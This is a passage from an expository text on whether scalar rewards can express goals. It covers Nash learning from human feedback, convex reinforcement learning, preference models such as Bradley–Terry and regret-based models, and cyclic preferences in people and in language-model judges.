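Kaufmann and colleagues credit Wang and colleagues with first considering this form of learning from human feedback, in 2023. Wang and colleagues turned the search for a minimax winner into an ordinary multi-agent learning problem. Two players act in independent copies of the environment, and neither sees the other's copy. The first player's reward, given at the end, is the probability that a person prefers its trajectory to the second player's. An equilibrium of this game, in which neither player can gain by changing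 its own policy, gives a minimax winner of the original problem. If people's preferences depend only on where each trajectory ends, both players can use existing algorithms designed for rewards that an opponent chooses. The method needs numerical rewards during learning even though no fixed reward describes the goal.

Munos and colleagues applied the idea to language models and named it Nash learning from human feedback, after the Nash equilibrium of the game. Instead of a reward model, they train a preference model that takes two responses and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. They also penalise both players for diverging from the initial language model, which guarantees a single equilibrium. In each round of their algorithm, Nash-MD, the current model is trained to beat a blend of itself and the initial model. They prove that the latest policy approaches the equilibrium,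 so they don't need to store and average earlier policies, which is useful when each policy is a large language model.

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarizing online posts, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The judge preferred the best version of Nash-MD to a model trained with an ordinary reward 59.8% of the time. A version trained only against itself won 48.9% of its comparisons with the same reward-trained model, and one trained only against the initial model won 14.8%. The researchers warn that the comparison with ordinary training isn't fair, because the two methods relied on different learned models and had not been fully tuned. The results show that the method is practical, but because the judge was a language model, they give little evidence about whether it serves people with cyclic preferences better.

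Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects a diverse population better than a reward does. In their example, three groups each have one strong preference and are otherwise indifferent. The first group prefers b to a, the second a to c, and the third c to b. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium without a penalty is to choose a 35% of the time, b 35% and c 30%. A model trained on a Bradley–Terry reward chooses a every time. If the first group grows slightly larger than the other two, the equilibrium changes only slightly, but the model trained on the reward switches entirely to b.

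This advantage depends on preferences forming a cycle. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers a population split almost evenly between two options. If 51% prefer the first option, it beats every mixture that includes the second. Nash learning and ordinary training then both choose it every time, and the other 49% never get what they want. With a minimax winner, an option can also become less likely to be chosen when people rank it higher. The paper proposes a method that gives each group's favourite option a probability tied to the group's size.

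Later work has extended the approach. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple form of self-play converges under a more realistic model of policies than many earlier analyses use. It also identifies a possible source of instability and proposes a more stable version. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) adapt self-play to image generators. They trained two versions of Stable Diffusion on a large set of human choices between images, and report better results than earlier preference-based methods. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) use minimax winners to compare AI agents rather than train them. For each kind of task, every agent with positive probability in the equilibrium counts as a winner, so a leaderboard doesn't have to put agents that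 beat one another in a circle into a single order.

### The money pump

The main objection, which Bowling and colleagues share, is that a cycle of preferences isn't a coherent goal. Suppose the manager alone prefers route a to b, b to c and c to a, and the hospital currently uses c. A consultant offers to switch it to b for £1, and the manager accepts. The manager then pays another £1 to switch from b to a, and a third to switch from a to c. The hospital has now lost £3 and is using its original route again, so the consultant can repeat the trades, which philosophers call a money pump.

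A manager who foresees the whole sequence could refuse the first offer. But refusing means keeping c when b is available and preferred, so the pairwise preferences no longer determine what the manager does.

Cyclic preferences of this kind also violate independence. With the three-way cycle at ⅔, a beats b. Now mix each of them equally with c. Half a and half c beats half b and half c with probability

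¼ × (⅔ + ⅓ + ⅓ + ½) ≈ 0.46,

so the shared part has reversed the order.

The objection is strong when the preferences belong to one person. Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments found intransitive choices, but many people who noticed a circle in their own choices would call it a mistake and correct it. An engineer would then do better to help them find the goal behind their choices than to train a robot on the circle.

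But a group's choice need not be one person's goal. Dudík and colleagues point out that a population's preferences can be intransitive even when each member's are transitive. When the votes of the hospital's nurse, porter and manager form a cycle, none of them has made a mistake that needs correcting.

A defender of scalar reward can answer that the group should add up its members' scores instead of counting votes. In the table, each route has a total of 15, so the three routes tie and the cycle disappears. But the totals depend on the scale each person uses, and changing a person's scale doesn't change their votes. If we double the manager's scores, the totals become 24, 23 and 22, and a comes first. If we multiply the nurse's scores by five instead, the totals become 23, 19 and 27, and c comes first. A scalar goal for the group is therefore possible, but these votes can't determine it without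 some way to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

The money pump still works on the group if the three staff vote on each of the consultant's offers separately, because each offer passes by two votes to one. The minimax winner for this vote is a lottery that gives each route a probability of ⅓. Before the draw, no single route wins more than half of its comparisons with the lottery, so the consultant has no swap to sell the group. After the draw, another route always beats the chosen one by two votes to one, so the staff have to agree in advance not to vote again. That is a drawback if the robot uses one route for years. It matters less for a chatbot, which makes a new draw for each conversation.

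## Whether a reward must match the whole ranking, and whether it may change during training

Many of the failures so far are in ranking all policies correctly from best to worst. A hospital that will run only one robot may not need a full ranking, because if training produces a good policy, it hardly matters how the reward ranks the bad ones.

### Making one policy optimal

A Markov reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current state. In Skalse and Abate's construction, the reward in each state is 0 for the action that the desired policy takes and −1 for every other action. The desired policy then has a return of 0, and any policy that sometimes takes a different action has a negative expected return.

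The designer can also accept several actions in a state by giving each of them a reward of 0. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any Markov reward, each state has a list of optimal actions, and the optimal policies are those that always choose from these lists.

The construction shows that a reward exists but gives little help in finding one. Like Pitis's formula, it requires the designer to already know the right action in every state, which would make training the robot unnecessary.

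### The order of imperfect policies

Skalse and Abate still require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best policy in complex settings such as robotics. The designer usually ends up with an imperfect policy, and the reward affects which one.

Suppose a patient is standing in the robot's way. The robot should wait, but it could also squeeze past, which startles the patient, or push through, which may injure them. The construction assigns a reward of −1 to either mistake, so a policy that squeezes past in 2% of encounters scores −0.02 and one that pushes through in 1% scores −0.01. If training stops short of the optimum, this reward favours the more dangerous policy.

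A designer who cares only about the final behaviour can reply that many rewards have the same optimum, and some are better than others. Giving a reward of −1 for squeezing past and −100 for pushing through changes the two scores to −0.02 and −1. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) develops a related method that starts from a reward with the right optimal policies and searches for another that is easier to learn from. Every policy that is optimal under the new reward must also be optimal under the old one, but the order of the other policies may change.

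The argument from imperfect training is sound, but it doesn't show that a reward must match the whole ranking. A designer only needs the reward to put the policies that training is likely to produce in roughly the right order, without serious mistakes. A reward with a large weight on safety can do this even though it misorders some lotteries with tiny risks. Designers would most like to know how much an agent can lose when a Markov reward only approximates its goal, but Skalse and Abate leave this question open.

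### Failures that survive the weaker test

The weaker test is more useful if it requires every policy that is optimal under the reward to be one of the best policies for the goal. If it required only that at least one of the best policies be optimal under the reward, a reward of 0 for everything would pass, because it makes every policy optimal.

In a finite environment, some Markov reward passes this test exactly when at least one of the goal's best policies is deterministic and depends only on the current state. This assumes that the goal ignores what the robot would do in states it never reaches. If such a policy exists, the construction with 0 and −1 gives a reward that passes. Otherwise no Markov reward passes, because every Markov reward has an optimal policy of this kind, which would not be one of the goal's best.

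| Goal | A best policy | Does some Markov reward pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Come back by the other route | Always CG | Yes |
| Run CC at least half the time | Always CC | Yes |
| Safety first, then speed | The fastest of the safest policies | Yes, if the designer knows the environment |
| Press the button that a visitor pressed | Copy the visitor | Only if the state records the visitor's choice |
| Shortest average time with at most 1% risk | The fast route on a quarter of runs | No |
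| Send two robots down different corridors | A coin toss for each robot | No |
| Follow a vote that forms a circle | A lottery over the three routes | No |

The first three goals fail only the stricter test, so they are weaker evidence against scalar reward than the others. The visitor's button goal requires memory, which can be supplied by adding the history to the state. That doesn't help with the last three goals, which involve chance. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which no Markov reward can make the only optimal policy.

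Engineers often want language models to randomise their answers to keep them varied. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) applies both tests to methods for doing this. It notes that ordinary training always has a deterministic optimum, as does training for the best of several answers under one reward, so neither guarantees variety.

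A bonus for randomness makes a randomised policy optimal, but it also changes how the other policies rank. Suppose answers A and B are right and score 1, C is wrong and scores 0, and the designer adds half the entropy of the model's choices. A model that picks from all three with equal probability is wrong a third of the time but scores ⅔ + ½ ln 3 ≈ 1.22, while a model that always answers A scores 1. The best policy under this objective still answers C about 6% of the time.

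GX-Chen and colleagues suggest treating variety as a response to uncertainty about the reward. Suppose half of users want A and half want B, and the model gives each user two answers, of which only the better one counts. Always answering A scores 0.5, while an even split between A and B scores 0.75. They prove that the even split is the only optimum in cases like this, so the best policy never gives a wrong answer. However, the random guesser also beats always answering A, with a score of 5/9. So the proposal corrects the optimum but still ranks some varied policies above policies with a higher average reward, which GX-Chen and colleagues count as a flaw in the rival methods.

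### Seventeen ways to state a goal

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 forms of objective by the stricter test, whether they can match the full ranking of policies, because it is the most sensitive. Sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable discards the order within each class, so any difference that shows up in this sorting also shows up in the full ranking.

Nine of the 17 forms fall into three groups of three, and the forms in each group can express exactly the same rankings:

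- One group consists of trajectory scores, functions of a run's return, and functions of several returns from the same run.
- A more expressive group assigns a number to a policy's distribution over trajectories, to its average visits to each state and action, or to its list of expected returns under several rewards.
- The third group is more expressive still. It ranks the same three things directly, without numbers, so it can include strict priorities that no number can represent.

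A function of a single return can express as much as an arbitrary trajectory score if the rewards give every trajectory a different return. The hospital robot's four runs have returns of 9, 7, 5 and 3, so a function that maps 7 and 5 to 1, and 9 and 3 to 0, expresses the goal of coming back by the other route. In long runs, however, the returns may be too close together for a computer to distinguish. The second group has a similar practical problem, because a list of expected returns may need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 400 rewards for 10 states and 4 actions.

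One of the paper's examples separates discounted Markov rewards from long-run average rewards. Suppose a robot has to stay at a patient's bedside, and each minute it either stays or leaves for good. A policy that leaves with probability α > 0 each minute will eventually leave, however small α is. If every minute at the bedside earns 1 point, the long-run average is 1 for always staying and 0 for every such policy.

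No discounted reward gives this ranking. With γ = 0.9 and the same points, always staying is worth 10, a policy with α = 1% is worth about 9.17, and one with α = 0.1% is worth about 9.91. Under any discounted Markov reward, a policy's value approaches that of always staying as α shrinks. If all the policies that might leave tied, their shared value would have to equal that of always staying, so always staying couldn't rank higher.

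Long-run averages have the opposite weakness, because they ignore how a run begins. Two routes to the same charger get the same average, although a Markov reward can easily favour one of them. Linear temporal logic states a goal as a formula that each run either satisfies or doesn't. In a deterministic environment, it can therefore only sort deterministic policies into two classes, so it can't rank three of them from best to worst.

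Under the weaker test, the bedside example no longer shows a goal that scalar rewards cannot express, because giving one point for each minute at the bedside makes always staying the only optimal policy. The example of the two routes still does, because no long-run average reward can make only the better route optimal.

Subramani and colleagues found that five forms of objective can each express some ranking that none of the other four can: long-run averages, temporal logic, reward machines, rewards with a term for randomness, and functions of one expected return. They conclude that no form is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current methods. They prove their claims about expressiveness, but their claim about optimisation is a judgement that they leave for future work to study in detail.

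The comparison by Subramani and colleagues is also limited to policies that depend only on the current state. If policies may use the history, two policies can have the same average visits and still earn different amounts from a reward machine, so some of the relations change. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that, at least when there are finitely many possible trajectories, someone who accepts independence and continuity has little reason to go beyond trajectory scores.

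### A game that sets the reward

The goals that fail even the weaker test require randomized policies, and for many of them a reward that changes during training is enough. Zahavy and colleagues study goals that depend on how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. They require the goal to be convex, meaning that mixing two policies' visits never gives a worse result than the average of the two policies' results. Examples include covering states evenly, copying how an expert divides its time, and keeping an average cost below a limit.

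They turn such a goal into a game between two algorithms, a policy player and a player that sets the reward. For even coverage, measured by visitation entropy, we can write the game down directly. The reward player names a split q of the agent's time between the states and pays −ln q(s) for time in state s, so a state with a small share in q pays well. If d is the agent's actual split, then

H(d) = min over q of Σ d(s) × (−ln q(s)),

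and the minimum occurs at q = d. The policy player tries to make this sum large and the reward player tries to make it small. Since the reward player can always bring the payment down to H(d) by naming the actual split, the policy player does best by choosing the split with the highest entropy. And for any fixed q, the policy player faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Zahavy and colleagues obtain the same kind of game for every convex goal from Fenchel duality, which describes a convex function by its tangents.

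A simple strategy for the reward player is to name the agent's average split so far. Take the cleaning robot that picks one of two wards at the start of each run and stays there, and suppose it begins by choosing the left ward 90% of the time:

| Round | Left ward's share this round | Left ward's average share so far | Next reward for left | Next reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
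| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

After round 1, entering the right ward earns more reward, so the best policy is always to go right. That brings the left ward's average share below half, so the left ward earns more reward in round 3, and so on. Each policy from round 2 onwards meets the goal poorly because it cleans only one ward. But a robot that picks one of the four policies at random for each run enters the left ward 47.5% of the time, and the entropy of its choice of ward is 0.692, compared with a maximum of 0.693.

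Zahavy and colleagues prove that the average of the policies approaches the best policy if both players use no-regret algorithms. With typical algorithms, the error after K rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The guarantee in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) also applies to a mixture of policies. Engineers can replace the mixture with one randomised policy that takes each action in each state as often as the mixture does, so they don't have to store every policy. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) builds such a policy for warehouses after solving a series of ordinary problems with changing rewards.

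The same approach works for the hospital's 1% limit on risk, where a fixed penalty of 100 minutes per accident made every mixture of the two routes tie. Suppose the designer adjusts the penalty after each round in proportion to how far the risk was above or below the limit. Taking the fast route, which has a 4% risk, raises the penalty by three units, while taking the slow route, which has no risk, lowers it by one. The penalty can stay near 100 only if the robot takes the fast route in a quarter of the rounds, which is the best policy under the limit.

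The reward in these methods depends on how often the current policy visits each state, so those frequencies must be estimated. In a large environment, that can be harder than estimating an ordinary return. These methods also don't replace memory. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) points out that goals about average visits are good at ranking policies but can't fully rank trajectories. Suppose one hospital robot chooses between CC and GG by coin toss, and another chooses between CG and GC the same way. Both take the corridor half the time on each leg, so their average visits are identical, although only the second comes back by the other route.

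### Win rates as a changing reward

Self-Play Preference Optimization also changes the reward during training, because it rewards each run by how often that run beats runs from the current policy. Both methods' guarantees apply to an average of policies, and all options used in the final mixture receive equal rewards.

In convex reinforcement learning, the changing reward is the slope of a fixed function of the agent's visits. An engineer can compute this function at any time to check progress. In the cleaning example, the entropy of the average rose from 0.33 to 0.69 over four rounds. A win rate can't be used to check progress this way, because every policy wins exactly half its comparisons against itself.

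When preferences between policies form a cycle, no function that gives each policy one number can represent them, because numbers cannot be ranked in a cycle. In the convex case, the reward changes during training but the goal can still be written as one number for each policy, whereas a win rate depends on which two policies are compared.

### Consequences for the reward hypothesis

With both methods, a sequence of scalar rewards can lead to behaviour that no fixed reward singles out. This preserves part of the reward hypothesis's appeal, because the agent still receives one number at every moment and tries to earn more of it. Engineers can therefore keep their existing algorithms even when no fixed reward expresses the goal. Zahavy and colleagues show that any algorithm that solves ordinary reinforcement-learning problems can also solve convex ones.

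But Sutton's hypothesis is about what goals are, and the result counts against that claim, at least for fixed rewards. In the cleaning example, the reward in round 2 favors going right and the reward in round 3 favors going left. As the average split becomes even, the rewards for going left and right both approach ln 2, or about 0.69, and a new robot trained on that final reward would have no reason to prefer one policy to another. In Abel and Ho's terms, none of these rewards means "cover both wards evenly". The entropy function has that meaning, and the reward player calculates each reward from it.

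Sutton's wording of the reward hypothesis allows a defender to treat training as one long run, in which the reward for entering a ward depends on earlier visits. But the goal then applies to the whole training process, and the hospital wanted a policy that would still cover both wards after training stopped.

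## Whether comparisons carry enough information, and how well real ones fit a score

So far the goal has been known, and the question has been whether a reward can express it. Engineers who train on preferences don't know the goal, only which of two options people preferred. These comparisons may leave out something that the reward depends on, or they may follow a pattern that no score fits.

### What an order leaves out

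Suppose a robot can take a safe action, which always earns 0, or a risky one, which leads to a win or a loss with equal probability. In an example from Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, two rewards put the three results in the same order but recommend opposite actions:

| | Loss | Safe result | Win | Average of the risky action | Best action |
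|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward | −10 | 0 | 11 | 0.5 | Risky |
| Another reward | −10 | 0 | 9 | −0.5 | Safe |

People who never make mistakes would give the same answers under either reward, however many single runs they compared. To tell the rewards apart, the engineer has to ask whether people prefer the safe result for certain or an even chance of a win or a loss. This question compares distributions, as did the break-even gambles that determined the drinks' scores.

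Counting which policy wins more comparisons can't always identify the one with the higher average reward. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Xu, Wang and colleagues compare a policy that always earns 0.01 with one that earns 1 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. The second earns ten times as much on average but wins only 10% of error-free comparisons.

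Some kinds of error make the answers more informative. Suppose the chance of preferring one run to another is ½ plus half the difference between their rewards. The second policy then wins 99.5% of the time when it earns 1 and 49.5% of the time when it earns nothing. Overall it wins 54.5% of the time, which is ½ plus half the difference between the two policies' average rewards. Xu and colleagues base their learning guarantees on the more general assumption that a better policy's win rate exceeds 50% by an amount at least proportional to its advantage in expected return. Error-free comparisons can violate this assumption when the environment involves chance.

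Comparisons of short clips can also fail to show whether a robot should finish its task. Suppose a robot loses a point for each step until it reaches its goal. If we add 2 to every reward, it gains a point for each step and should never reach the goal. But this change raises the total rewards of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the Bradley–Terry probabilities don't change. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason engineers often make every run last the same number of steps, which removes the problem.

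### Reading strength from disagreement

The Bradley–Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently people express it. If the rewards in the table are divided by ten, a loss is worth −1 and a win is worth 1.1 or 0.9. The model then predicts that people prefer the safe result to the loss 73.1% of the time. It predicts that they prefer the win to the safe result 75.0% of the time if the win is worth 1.1, and 71.1% if it is worth 0.9. The engineer can therefore work out whether the risk is worth taking, although detecting a difference this small requires hundreds or thousands of answers.

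With the original numbers, this is impractical. The model predicts that about one person in 22,000 would prefer the loss to the safe result. About one in 60,000 would prefer the safe result to a win worth 11, and one in 8,000 would prefer it to a win worth 9. In a dataset of ordinary size, the answers would almost certainly be unanimous.

Scores also have no best fit when answers are unanimous. If everyone who compares A with B prefers A, a larger difference in scores always makes the data more probable. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes Identity Preference Optimization, which addresses this tendency in Direct Preference Optimization. It penalises the squared difference between 1 and the margin by which the model favours the preferred response. If a share p of people prefer one response, the average penalty is lowest when the model favours it by a margin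 of 2p − 1, which is 0.5 for a 75% majority and 1 for unanimity. The margins stay finite, but every unanimous preference gets the same one, whether the worse run scuffed a wall or injured a patient.

More importantly, how much people agree may not reflect how strongly they prefer one option. If the number of doses appears on the screen, everyone will prefer 101 to 100, although the difference hardly matters. A near miss in a dark corridor matters much more, but some people won't notice it. Disagreement between people can also mislead the model. If three quarters of the staff strongly prefer the corridor and the rest strongly prefer the garden, the model infers the same difference in scores as it would from one nearly indifferent person who picks the corridor 75% of the time. Christiano and colleagues allow for random answers, which covers careless mistakes but doesn't correct either of these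 errors.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

The usual model also assumes that people compare the rewards earned within each clip. Knox and colleagues doubt this. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't yet hit, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The second clip has the lower return because it contains the only penalty, but most people would probably prefer it.

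They propose that people instead judge how far each clip departs from the best possible behaviour. Let V\*(s) be the expected return from state s if the agent acts optimally, and let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return if it first takes action a and then acts optimally. The regret of the action is

V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a),

which is 0 for an optimal action and positive for any other. A clip's regret is the sum over its actions, and the chance of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

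1 / (1 + exp(regret of clip 1 − regret of clip 2)).

In a deterministic environment, a clip's regret equals V\* at its start minus the sum of its return and V\* at its end. Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and loses a point for each step. If it takes two steps towards the goal, the clip has a return of −2 and ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it takes two steps in the wrong direction, the return is still −2, but the clip ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The return model predicts an even split between these clips, whereas the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first.

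In theory, error-free comparisons based on regret would also reveal whether the safe or the risky action is better. If a win is worth 11, the risky action has no regret whether it wins or loses, and the safe action has a regret of 0.5. If a win is worth 9, the safe action has no regret and the risky one has 0.5. Knox and colleagues prove more generally that unlimited comparisons of this kind, covering every pair of clips of a given length, determine a reward with the correct optimal policies.

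This extra information comes from the people making the comparisons, who must recognise optimal behaviour and prefer a wise but losing gamble to a safe result. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or results, depending on their training and on how the question is presented.

To test the model on people, Knox and colleagues recruited workers online and taught them a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. The van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and pays a small cost for most moves. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They measured how well each model predicted answers that it had not been fitted to:

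| Model | Average loss (lower is better) | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
| Return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the loss into a geometric average. Regret predicted the answers better than return did, but neither predicted them closely. With enough data, the rewards learned from the answers under either model led to nearly optimal policies, and the regret model did so more often with small samples. The participants had been told the rewards in dollars, so the experiment tests how people compare clips in a single task when they know the goal.

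The result shows that a reward model can fit badly because it makes a wrong assumption about what people compare. It isn't evidence against scalar reward, because regret is calculated from a reward function and gives each clip one number. The two models agree when people compare complete runs that start in the same state and involve no chance.

### When neither option is better

People may also be unable to say which run is better. Christiano and colleagues let them decline to compare two clips and left those pairs out of training. But a refusal can be informative. Score three runs for safety and speed:

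A = (3, 2), A′ = (2, 1), B = (1, 4)

A is safer and faster than A′, but someone who won't trade safety against speed can't rank either of them against B. A single score can't represent this by tying both with B, because A would then tie with A′, as in the example of the tea and the free biscuit. Separate scores for safety and speed can represent it, if one run counts as better only when it is at least as good on both and better on at least one.

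Drago, Mussi and Metelli show in *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* that a list of scores can represent any transitive preference of this kind over a finite set of trajectories. Finding the shortest such list is NP-hard.

A later paper turns this into a model for learning. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people give four answers: the first run is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first run's advantage on each. The model gives every answer a weight:

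- first better: (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
- second better: −(δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ |δ₁ − δ₂| / √2 + β

The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its weight. The numbers α and β describe how readily the person says "equal" and "incomparable", and γ describes how sensitive they are to conflict between the objectives. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = √2/4, the model predicts:

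| Advantage of the first run (δ₁, δ₂) | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 94% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| (8, −8) | 2% | 2% | 5% | 92% |
| (0, 0) | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |

If there is only one objective and the last two answers are impossible, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

Fitting the model is harder than fitting a single score. The answer "incomparable" is likely when δ is (8, −8) or (−8, 8) but unlikely at (0, 0), halfway between them. The penalty for predicting that answer badly is therefore higher in the middle than at either end, so a program that improves the fit in small steps may get stuck on one side. Drago and colleagues prove that every model with sensible predictions for extreme cases has some difficulty of this kind when there are two or more objectives. If the program finds the best fit, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√N with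 N comparisons. If it gets stuck, the bound on the error includes another term, proportional to how often people answer "incomparable", which more data doesn't remove.

Even a perfect fit does not fully determine the objectives, because the weights depend only on the sum of the advantages and how far apart the advantages are. Drago and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.5) that unlimited comparisons, if varied enough, determine the sum of the objectives for every trajectory. With two objectives, the comparisons also determine each one, except for which is which and how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well. The paper illustrates this ambiguity in a small grid world with two and three objectives.

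With two objectives, any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones, so the result is still useful. With three, the guarantee is only approximate for some weightings, and with more than three it covers only weightings close to equal. The method also requires the engineer to know the number of objectives. It treats every "incomparable" answer as a conflict between objectives, although people may give that answer because a clip is unclear.

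None of this determines which acceptable compromise the robot should choose. The model identifies the policy that maximises the sum, but someone who refused to trade safety against speed hasn't endorsed that sum.

### Cycles in human choice

The classic evidence that one person's preferences can form a cycle comes from Tversky's 1969 experiments. In one, eight students, selected from 18 after a first session, chose between five gambles that ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning $5 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4. They compared each pair 20 times. Neighbouring gambles had nearly the same odds, so the larger prize was tempting, and several students usually chose it. Between the two extremes, where the difference in odds was harder to ignore, these students usually chose the better odds, which completed a cycle.

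The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Tversky had selected the students for signs of intransitivity and a few inconsistent choices can produce a cycle by chance. When Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a more suitable test, they found a statistically significant violation of transitivity for only one of the eight students.

Michel Regenwetter and colleagues raised another objection in 2011. Suppose a person's ranking of three options changes from day to day. It is a > b > c on a third of days, b > c > a on another third, and c > a > b on the rest. The person then prefers a to b, b to c and c to a two thirds of the time, just like the nurse, the porter and the manager together, even though their preferences are transitive on every single day.

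If a person always has some ranking, even if it varies, the probabilities of preferring a to b, b to c and c to a can add up to at most 2, because no single ranking satisfies more than two of the three. A cycle with probabilities of ⅔ passes this test, with a sum of exactly 2, but the earlier cycle with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 fails, with a sum of 2.1. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies, and concluded that many were consistent with transitive preferences that vary.

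This supports the view that a coherent goal contains no cycle. It is less useful to an engineer, because no single score fits a cycle in which each option is preferred to the next in ⅔ of comparisons, whether those comparisons come from three people or from one person who keeps changing their mind.

The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how badly a score fits. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, point out that it need not rise as preferences become less transitive. Their model splits the log-odds for each pair into a difference between scores and a cyclic remainder.

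Probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have log-odds of 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39, which add up to 2.64. The circulating part is a third of that, 0.88, on each side of the triangle. Subtracting it leaves −0.47 for a over b, −0.03 for b over c and 0.51 for c over a, which scores can reproduce because they add up to 0, apart from rounding. These scores put c slightly above b, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to equal amounts of data gives b and c the same score. This illustrates a warning from Okahara and colleagues that, for win-or-lose data, the ordinary fit does not reliably recover the part of the preferences that scores explain. They applied their model to two datasets on animal dominance.

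### Cycles in the judgements of language models

Engineers increasingly use language models to compare answers, and these judgements contain cycles too. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measures them by giving a judge three models' answers to the same instruction. Its strict measure is the share of instructions on which the judge's verdicts violate transitivity. If the judge is certain that A beats B and B beats C, this measure treats a 49% chance of preferring A to C the same as a 0% chance, so the paper adds a softer measure of the violation's size.

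Any such rate needs a baseline. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, of which two are cycles, so a judge that tosses a coin each time produces a cycle in 25% of triples. A judge that follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly also produces some by chance. If three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the judge compares each pair once, the chance of a cycle is

2 × 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119 ≈ 12.7%.

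With scores of 6, 3 and 0, the chance of a cycle is about 0.4%. So if a judge's verdicts are noisy, cycles should be more common among answers of similar quality. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites earlier work that found this pattern. Because noise alone could produce it, the pattern is weak evidence that the underlying preferences are cyclic.

Repeated comparisons give better evidence. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is equally likely to occur in either direction, so chance is a poor explanation if a judge keeps producing the same cycle.

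Differences between judges also suggest that many cycles are errors. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer cycles with the stronger judge GPT-4o than with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. But asking a judge to reason before comparing two answers increased both its accuracy and the number of cycles, so fewer cycles don't always mean better judgement.

*ELSPR* (2025) reports that changing the judge's instructions has helped only a little, and proposes removing intransitive preferences from the data used to train judges. This makes sense if the cycles are mistakes, but if they come from a divided population, as in the vote on the robot's routes, removing them also removes evidence of the division.

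Ordinary preference datasets are often not enough to determine which explanation is right. A preference cycle needs at least three answers to the same prompt, so a dataset with only two answers per prompt can't contain one, even if people would have shown cyclic preferences when comparing more answers.

### Reward models that allow cycles

Researchers have also tested whether reward models predict preferences better when they can represent cycles. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose the General Preference Model, which gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, response i is a point (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the logarithm of the odds of preferring i to j is

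xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ.

A model can give each response two numbers, x and y, and calculate the probability that response i beats response j by applying the logistic function to xᵢyⱼ − xⱼyᵢ. If every response has y = 1, the formula becomes xᵢ − xⱼ, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If we plot each response as a point (x, y), the formula is positive when j's direction from the origin is less than half a turn anticlockwise from i's. Three responses evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin therefore form a cycle in which each beats the next about 70% of the time. Longer lists of numbers can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences among a finite set of responses. The model processes each response once, whereas a model that reads two responses together has to process every pair.

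Zhang and colleagues built four sets of cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses that AI systems had rated on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted 100% of the preferences in each set, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50% and 62.9%. A score can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, or 66.7%, so only 33.3 percentage points of the gain require a model that allows cycles. A better-fitted score could have achieved the other 4 to 17 points. The test also doesn't measure how often people's preferences form cycles, because the researchers built the cycles.

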